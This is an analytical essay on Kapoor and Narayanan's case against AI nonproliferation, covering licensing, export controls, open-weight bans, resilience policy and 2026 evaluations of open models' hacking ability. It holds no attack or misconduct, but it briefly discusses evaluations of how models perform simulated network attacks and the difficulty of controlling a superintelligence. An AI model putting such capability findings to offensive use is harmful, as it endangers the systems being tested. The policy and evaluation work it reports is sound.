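# Kapoor and Narayanan's case against AI nonproliferation

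## What do Kapoor and Narayanan argue, and what do they propose instead?

AI nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful artificial intelligence capabilities. The term comes from nuclear arms control, as does the basic idea that governments can keep watch over the companies or states that hold a dangerous capability if there are only a few of them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued against nonproliferation since 2023. They hold that governments could not keep powerful capabilities in a few hands for long, and that trying would make society less safe. They instead propose resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, built up before the harm occurs. They also propose measures that help people put AI to good use.

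Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) first made the case against nonproliferation in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, when OpenAI and others were proposing that developers should need a license to build the most powerful models. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, published in September 2024, mainly criticizes AI that does not work as its sellers promise, although Kapoor told Justin Hendrix (2024), in an interview also titled *AI Snake Oil*, that he and Narayanan were both optimistic about AI in knowledge work. They made their full argument against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. In May 2026, in a second essay for the institute, they replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economics but thought that the dangers of AI justified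 "extraordinary" government action.

### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still have major effects. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The rival view is that AI will become a superintelligence, a highly autonomous system far more capable than people, but they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

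Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish four parts of how AI changes society. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require changes to firms, social norms and laws. A laboratory can invent new methods quickly, but the large economic effects come only with diffusion, which can remain slow.

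Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the pattern with the electrification of factories. They rely on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power barely showed up in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little efficiency from electrifying until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line. The redesign required new buildings and new ways of organizing work, which industries could find only by experiment. It also gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train differently.

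Kapoor and Narayanan expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades in much the same way. Even when a new product is free and available to everyone at once, people take time to change how they work. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so developers have to learn sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Where errors are dangerous, safety testing and regulation slow each round of improvement. They cite a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, and a snapshot of use is weak evidence of how fast use can grow. Narayanan told his audience of AI researchers in July 2026 that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and that the need to adapt had reached their field first.

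In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their thesis that a long causal chain lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so governments, firms and individuals can intervene at many points after development. The guide describes their economic and safety arguments as largely different and accepts that a reader may agree with only one of them. Their safety argument does not assume slow economic diffusion. Their case on deliberate misuse depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

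### The argument against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor give three examples of nonproliferation: export controls on hardware or software that limit which countries can build or run powerful AI, license requirements for building or distributing it, and bans on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it.

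Their case consists of two arguments with a common conclusion. One concerns enforcement:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organizations share their code, data and training methods.
2. States and well-funded organizations can already afford to train the best models, and falling costs keep bringing others within reach.
3. Malicious actors can ignore a license requirement. To stop them a government has to find them, for instance by monitoring data centers, and this takes unprecedented international coordination and harsher measures as training gets cheaper.
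4. Governments therefore cannot keep a powerful capability in a few hands for long.

The other concerns harm, and would matter even if enforcement worked for a time:

5. Restrictions reduce competition, so that many applications come to depend on the same model and share its weaknesses.
6. Reliance on restriction draws attention away from other defenses. One failure, such as a leak of a model's weights, then finds society unprepared.
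7. Restrictions keep powerful models from people who would use them for protection, among them security teams searching their own systems for flaws and safety researchers outside the few permitted companies.
8. Nonproliferation therefore makes society less resilient and, with limited exceptions, worsens the risks of AI in the long run.

From the two arguments together they conclude that policymakers should reject nonproliferation and make resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risk.

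The arguments depend on each other more than the numbering suggests. Even if no restriction can last, a temporary one might be worth having for the delay, so Kapoor and Narayanan need the harms to rule it out. The warning about an unprepared society, in turn, has force only if restrictions do fail. The loss of competition, however, requires only that law-abiding companies obey the rules while attackers ignore them. Most of the harms in the 2023 post were of this kind, concerning what a few large companies could do with their position, from setting the limits of acceptable speech to dominating policy debates. The 2025 essay added the warning about brittleness.

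They also use "nonproliferation" more broadly, for a mindset about who should control an AI system. Control can lie with governments, model developers, application developers, the organizations that deploy the system, or its end users. The nonproliferation mindset places control as near the top of that list as possible, while the resilience mindset usually places it as low as possible. In this broader sense, a company practices nonproliferation when it removes dangerous knowledge from its own model, even if anyone may use the model afterwards. The argument about enforcement applies much less to such a case because no government has to catch anyone, so the objection has to rest almost entirely on the argument about harms.

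### Resilience in four categories

Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who in 2017 described it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Marchant and Stevens compared resilience with three other ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution both work in advance, and suit AI badly because its risks are hard to establish before people use it. Liability, which makes someone pay for damage afterwards, does better, but causes are often uncertain and the fear of lawsuits can discourage development. With resilience, a society prepares in advance so that it can respond to harm and limit the damage.

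Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish shocks from harms. The theft of a company's model weights is a shock, and so is the sudden release of an open-weight model with new offensive uses. A resilient society makes shocks less likely to cause harm and limits the harm when they do. They propose four categories of measures to build this resilience.

| Category | Examples | If AI became a superintelligence |
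|---|---|---|
| Broad societal resilience | Protecting the free press, fair labor markets and other foundations of democracy | Still useful |
| Groundwork for technical defenses and policymaking | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, AI literacy | Still useful |
| Defenses that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Still useful |
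| Measures suited to normal technology | Competition, including open model releases; wide access to AI for defense; several regulators instead of one | Might make it harder to control |

They call everything in the first three rows "no regret" policy and hope that people with very different fears can support it. There is some basis for this hope. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, they and three of *AI 2027*'s authors agreed on transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A government could adopt all of these measures and still restrict powerful models. The main conflict with nonproliferation is in the last row, where Kapoor and Narayanan want to promote the open releases that a nonproliferation policy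 would ban. They admit that the policies in this row could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay gives more practical detail. For cybersecurity, they want bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report software flaws, to cover more than technology companies' products. They also want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot now afford it. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. These measures are hard to bring about because legislators have to fund them and agencies have to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming.

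### Policies for diffusion

If a technology's benefits arrive only when people use it, slow diffusion delays them too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, with large effects on their growth and power. They want governments to invest in what they call the complements of automation, which become more valuable as automation increases. These include AI literacy, workforce training, and open data, especially the government's own, which would let people apply AI to records they cannot now access. Private companies will probably spend too little on these complements because everyone shares the benefits.

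Regulation can help as well. The ESIGN Act of 2000 helped people trust online transactions by making electronic signatures and records legally valid in the United States. It is often unclear how liability law applies to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with small drones before the Federal Aviation Administration set out rules for them in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then multiplied. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the clearer rules, though a young industry might well have grown without them.

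Badly drawn rules can slow AI's diffusion. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" could place software that reads scanned forms under the same burden as software that makes decisions about customers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue for flexible rules rather than fewer rules, and they call the choice between regulation and diffusion a false one. They also want stronger safety nets for people harmed by automation, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Diffusion also helps resilience because, according to the Asterisk statement, defenders who already use AI can work out how to use it against AI-enabled attacks.

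### The superintelligence condition

The argument depends on AI remaining a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation looks appealing and is possibly necessary, since governments could monitor the handful of actors who controlled it. They see little room for compromise, because central control might contain a superintelligence but would worsen the abuses of power that they expect from people and companies using ordinary AI, while wide access would have the reverse effect. They also don't think policymakers can settle the question by estimating the probability of catastrophe, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to work from. They advise governments to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They recommend the measures in the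 fourth category "cautiously" and only "for now", and they ask policymakers to become better prepared to change course.

The 2025 essay names no threshold for doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan came closer to one later that year in the Asterisk statement, which defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They concede that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. Narayanan made a similar reservation in July 2026, saying that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI.

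In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research organization, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Its aims include measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement and giving early warning of its effects. They still expect highly capable models to be widely available and want resilience to become central. But early warning is more useful for policies that a government can reverse, for example by replacing several regulators with one or withdrawing support for competition. A government cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so for open releases the warning would have to come before the developer publishes the weights.

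## Can access to a dangerous AI capability be restricted for long?

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about enforcement depends on whether a government could find developers who ignore a license requirement. They noted in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training takes a great deal of computing, so a government could require data centers to report any customer who uses more than a set amount, and then investigate.

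Surveillance of data center customers works only while training a dangerous model takes far more computing power than ordinary customers use. Better hardware and algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less, so the government has to keep lowering the reporting threshold. Each reduction puts more harmless customers under surveillance and extends it to smaller data centers in more countries. An evader can move to any country that does not take part. Eventually, too many people can afford the training for anyone to police them. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that licensing only the most powerful models, as OpenAI proposed, might be more feasible, but that a government would still need extraordinary powers against any capable developer who refused to comply. They concluded that restriction could delay access by a few years "at most".

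### What it costs to train a model

Their example in 2023 was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 60 days:

384 GPUs × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 GPU-hours

Amazon rented out such a GPU for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, which puts the training run at $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated under $1 million, which fits only the low end of that range, though they note that bulk buyers usually pay less. These figures exclude the cost of staff, data and failed attempts.

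Kapoor and Narayanan used image recognition to show the long-term trend in training costs. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training a classifier to the same performance fell 44-fold, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a model like Falcon would cost about $50,000 to train five years later. But nobody now worries about models like Falcon. If a dangerous capability first cost $1 billion to train, the cost would take nearly 13 years to fall to $1 million at the same rate. To get there in three years, it would have to halve more often than every four months. The image recognition figures therefore support the claim that training costs fall, but not that they would fall far enough within a "few years".

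Costs for language models appear to fall faster, although the recent figures are for running a model, not training one. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote in 2025 that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared pairs of models by their advertised prices on hacking tasks that both solved every time. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that the US company Anthropic had released five months earlier, cost $12.50, or about 45 times as much. For another pair, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was only 2.5.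 Prices include each company's margin, so neither ratio shows exactly how much costs have fallen.

### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most capable set of systems at any given time. These get more expensive to train each year, so few organizations can build them, and those that do are easy to notice. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the power grid. Reaching that level may be very expensive for the first developer, but it then gets cheaper and the capability spreads. Terrorist misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world.

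Toner uses uranium to show how this affects enforcement. Suppose advances in weapons technology kept reducing how much uranium a bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become both more invasive and less effective. Unlike nuclear technology, AI has developed this way.

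Toner accepts that AI may soon make massively harmful attacks much easier and that one such attack could be catastrophic. She criticizes opponents of nonproliferation who stop once they have shown that it would fail. Her alternative starts from what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had earlier argued for adapting society to AI in *Societal adaptation to advanced AI* (2024).

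The buffer gets longer if better forecasts let defenders start sooner or if limited restrictions delay the date when everyone has the capability. Toner therefore supports the existing practice in which developers keep frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She rejects only attempts to block access indefinitely. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

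### How far open models lag behind

AISI has measured the buffer for hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For AI capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.

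AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later test suggests that this may take longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models, but was far behind the leading US models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. The lag evidently depends on the task and can widen after a jump by the leading models.

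Kapoor and Narayanan's own estimate of the delay has shrunk over the same period. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put the public "at most a few months" behind the frontier. Their 2023 estimate was based on when enough people could afford to train the model themselves, whereas the 2026 estimate is based on when a company that can afford the training publishes the weights or sells access, so that everyone else pays only to run the model.

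Publishing model weights spreads capabilities faster than falling training costs do, but it depends on the decisions of a handful of companies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and lists GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. If their developers stopped publishing, attackers would have to wait for training to become cheap, steal the weights, or get past the safeguards of a closed model. The figure of "a few months" therefore reflects current release policy rather than a technical limit. The cost figures don't show whether governments could change that policy.

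### The case for restriction

The most developed proposal for nonproliferation is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, but they do not try to keep them from China. They consider it implausible that companies could secure their models against a superpower's spies, and they rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers. Kapoor and Narayanan's point that rival states can match the frontier within months therefore counts against this plan only if companies in those states publish what they build.

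The proposal has three parts:

- **Compute security.** Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a license that names the buyer, and would report every resale. Inspectors would check that chips are where the records place them, with tamper-evident cameras to help. The chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorized country.
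- **Information security.** AI companies would protect weights and research well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Governments would agree to prohibit the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.
- **AI security.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of customers who want access to sensitive capabilities. Hendrycks and his coauthors would enforce this through liability for serious misuse. They doubt that licensing developers would work, because good practice changes every year.

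Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to increase resilience. Toner reads their proposal as a plan to block access indefinitely, but it is more modest than that. Their view of nonproliferation as temporary is close to Toner's own position, and not very far from Kapoor and Narayanan's. The remaining dispute is over how much time the controls would provide and how restrictive they would have to be.

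The case for nonproliferation relies heavily on the claim that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Its proponents cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that an actor with few chips will not lead the field. But keeping a capability from terrorists depends on how much computing it will need three years after someone first reaches it, which the correlation does not show.

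### Are chips like uranium?

Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck like the one that limits nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without material that is very hard to obtain, which in their view made nuclear nonproliferation "at least somewhat enforceable", though it still took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The comparison applies differently to training a model and to running one.

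| | Enriched uranium | Chips for training a frontier model | Chips for running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity needed | Has not collapsed over time | Up to hundreds of thousands, but fewer each year for the same capability | From specialized servers down to a personal device |
| Visibility | Few large enrichment plants | Large data centers with large power supplies | Rented servers and private machines |
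| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | One training run is enough for any number of copies | Each running copy needs computing |

Chips are a real bottleneck for training at the frontier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that US export controls have limited the computing available to Chinese companies. But the controls did not prevent DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive open-weight models, since developers who are short of chips find ways to do more with each one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and do serious unintended harm. In *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (2026), Schiffer concludes that export controls can cause delays but can no longer determine which country leads.

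Hardware barely limits who can run a model. Hedlin points out that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. The large ones need specialized hardware, but an attacker can rent it. At advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies an attacker could run at once, which might matter for a very large campaign.

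The deepest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that anyone can copy a published model, whereas a state that builds a bomb does not supply everyone else with one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a capability that others can use and improve. Chip controls meant to keep a capability from terrorists therefore have to stop every developer who would publish it, including wealthy companies in states that do not cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan flatly deny that there is a bottleneck, which goes too far for frontier training but is about right once anyone has released the weights.

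### Export controls, bans and verification in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. An essay in Lawfare treats the episode as evidence that denying models to rivals does not keep the United States ahead. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed such a restriction is hard to sustain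 while comparable capabilities remain available elsewhere.

The episode is weaker evidence than it looks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, not the newest ones. A better-designed rule might also avoid the immediate difficulty, which was sorting customers by nationality. The treatment of open-weight models is more telling. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, they have escaped these licensing requirements because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. The government thus restricted models whose weights had never left the country, while anyone could download the open ones.

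A ban on publishing weights would apply at the right moment, before release, but one country could do little with it alone. If the United States alone had a ban, its developers would stop publishing, but the Chinese models would stay online. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, question whether a government could implement a ban, and what it would mean for countries that want digital sovereignty. Governments also have no shared rule to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

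China's position matters most, and it is unsettled. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. That month Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that China was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. But Chinese firms have a commercial reason to keep publishing them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, because the firms give away the weights and sell the technology around them, which customers come to depend on.

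Even willing governments would have to check on each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Data centers are visible, operators could keep tamper-evident records, and special hardware could verify how a chip was used without revealing the training method. But records detailed enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. Daley adds that an AI agreement would need help from the other states that host chips. It would also apply only to the frontier, in Toner's sense, because a computation threshold does not catch a later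 developer who reaches an old capability with less computation.

The difference between frontier and fixed capabilities also helps explain a change in Kapoor and Narayanan's view. *AI as Normal Technology* gave export controls as its first example of the nonproliferation that policymakers should reject. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan called chip controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree. They now distinguish between restricting exports to protect a technological lead, which countries routinely do, and using the same controls to stop a dangerous capability from becoming widely accessible, which is far less effective. Toner had already written that chip controls are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement but a much more realistic way to limit who can build a world-class cluster. The revised position is easier to defend, but it no longer rejects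 everything on the 2025 list.

### What a delay of months is worth

Kapoor and Narayanan infer from the short delay that governments should put resilience first. They grant that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. A delay can be valuable even if it is shorter than the time defenders need. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers get an equally good open model after five. If the hospitals start immediately, they are exposed for seven months. Three more months of delay would reduce this to four. If they start only when the open model appears, they are exposed for 12 months however long the delay is, so restriction only postpones the harm.

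The value of a delay therefore depends on whether defenders use it and how long their work takes. Software developers can fix many flaws within months. Some of the biological defenses that Toner lists, such as a universal flu vaccine, are likely to take years, so a delay of a few months would help them little. AISI measured the lag only for hacking, not for biology. A longer restriction would be worth most in biology, where Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ban on publishing the weights of AI models with expert-level virology skills. That ban would need China's agreement and would have to come before the first such release.

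## Would restrictions concentrate power and make society less safe?

Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions do more harm than good, even when they give defenders a few more months. They predict that restrictions would strengthen a handful of companies, leave society dependent on one fragile defense, and give governments lasting power over what people may build, publish and research.

### The power of a few companies

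In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan expected that only a handful of companies would be able to develop the best models under a licensing system. Those companies would gain influence over speech as well as sales. A chatbot's developer decides what it will and won't discuss, and if most people write and look things up with a few developers' models, those decisions begin to limit which opinions are acceptable. The opinions a chatbot expresses may also change its users' views. Kapoor and Narayanan described the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. License holders could then dismiss their critics as outsiders who know nothing about AI.

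But the industry has become concentrated without a license requirement. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' production use of AI through APIs, which connect a customer's software to a model on the provider's computers. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models, and the figure leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware. Still, it suggests that restrictions would add to existing concentration. Training costs are a likely cause, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model, with or without a license requirement.

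Restriction would matter more just behind the frontier, where open-weight models give customers an alternative. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that many more American businesses were talking about open models after the US government's export order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems. A ban on open-weight models would remove the alternative that most limits what the leading companies can charge and what they can forbid customers to do.

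AI companies already forbid many uses of their models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a safeguard against distillation, the use of one model's outputs to help train another. If a user's requests looked like distillation, Anthropic gave them a weaker model without telling them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers saw this as an attempt to hamper open-source research. Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible.

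The argument about regulatory capture has become harder to make, because large AI companies evidently do not all want the restrictions that Kapoor and Narayanan expected them to seek. OpenAI proposed licenses in 2023, but in July 2026 it signed a joint letter against a ban on open weights, days after Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies had published it, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. The signers have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model.

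### Shared flaws and a single barrier

With fewer models, more applications depend on each one. Thousands of apps already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit that flaw in all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this software monoculture to Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when computer worms spread through flaws that millions of machines shared.

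Organizations that share a model also tend to make the same ordinary mistakes. Suppose a qualified candidate applies to five employers, and each uses a screening tool that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified candidates. If the tools make their mistakes independently, all five employers reject the candidate about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If the employers all use the same tool, they all reject the candidate 30% of the time.

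The Windows example supports the warning about monoculture better than it supports the argument against licensing. Windows became dominant without any licensing system, and Kapoor and Narayanan say people defended against worms with better operating systems, testing and patching. A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Open weights don't guarantee variety either. Lawfare notes that Rio de Janeiro's city government built its open model on Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone who builds on Qwen may inherit its flaws.

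Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that restrictions would be brittle. A leak of model weights, or a breakthrough that makes training much cheaper, could defeat them while schools, hospitals and power grids are still unprepared. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this to a dam breaking.

This argument assumes that restriction makes governments neglect other defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan give a plausible reason, that ordering a few companies to comply is easier than getting legislators and agencies to cooperate. But they offer no case in which AI controls reduced spending on resilience, and they note in their 2025 essay that governments have long spent too little on pandemic prevention, a shortfall that AI controls did not cause. Toner wants delay so that society has time to prepare, as do Hendrycks and his coauthors. A law could combine restriction with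 preparation, for instance by funding security work at hospitals whenever it delays a release.

Restriction also limits who can study a model's safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private groups joined the company's staff in testing Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. So outsiders can do useful work on a closed model, but they need the developer's cooperation, whereas anyone can examine an open-weight model's internals without asking.

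### The nonproliferation mindset

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the nonproliferation mindset, the preference for central control over AI. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives several examples of this mindset besides removing dangerous knowledge. A developer may prevent others from modifying its model, train the model to make safety decisions on its own, or give it more of a user's private data so it can judge the user's intentions.

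Kapoor and Narayanan use phishing to illustrate the problem. In a phishing attack, an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password. The attacker looks up the employee on social media and asks a model for a persuasive email. A marketer might make the same request, and the model cannot tell the two requests apart. A developer who wants the model to prevent phishing might therefore let it see the user's search history. This violates a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs, and it creates a new store of private data for attackers to steal. They would instead put the defenses in email filters, browsers and staff training.

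Kapoor and Narayanan see a paradox in how developers make AI safe, which is by giving it more autonomy and more access to data and resources. These same things would make a superintelligence powerful. Their point is convincing where a safety measure does give the model more power, but it does not apply to removing dangerous knowledge, which adds no power.

Removing knowledge from models might even help open development. Since frontier models are general-purpose, the ban that Hendrycks and his coauthors propose on open models with expert virology skills could eventually cover every leading open model. If developers could remove those skills so thoroughly that nobody could restore them, they could still release the models openly.

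### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Kapoor and Narayanan developed their argument about state power in their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their original essay as one of the wisest pieces on AI, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He suggested that the first country whose AI began to improve itself might gain a lasting advantage in global power, and cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that AI will reach that point by 2028.

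According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson's case for regulation is that AI's dangers are emergent. New abilities appear that the developers themselves did not foresee, so earlier technologies are a poor guide. Thompson concluded that the government must be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, but did not define "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks of it:

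- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before there is clear evidence that the harm will occur.
- It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also predict that restrictions would escalate. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights and then API access, and might go on to require approval for each new model or control where researchers can travel. They expect the same demands to return with the next powerful digital technology, so they ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they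 would stop.

The first two marks do not separate the measures Kapoor and Narayanan oppose from those they support. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is also precautionary, and it burdens honest laboratories to stop a rare attacker, though it probably burdens legitimate users much less than the measures they oppose. So a law against publishing models with dangerous biological skills is not extraordinary in kind, and its opponents have to show that its burdens would be too great or that it would fail. The third mark does identify a distinct problem, which concerns how a government acts more than what it restricts.

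The two sides are closer on emergent dangers than they appear in their exchange. Nobody can build a specific defense against an unforeseen ability, but testing before release may reveal it. Kapoor and Narayanan ranked voluntary testing low on their scale.

### Government control of models in 2026

President Trump established such a program on June 2, 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly states that it does not create a mandatory license.

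Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order had all three marks. Anthropic, an interested party, said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that nobody had shown it a harmful result. The order burdened every customer, including security teams that, as Kahn notes, were eager to use Mythos to find and fix flaws. Officials acted by letter, without a public process. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

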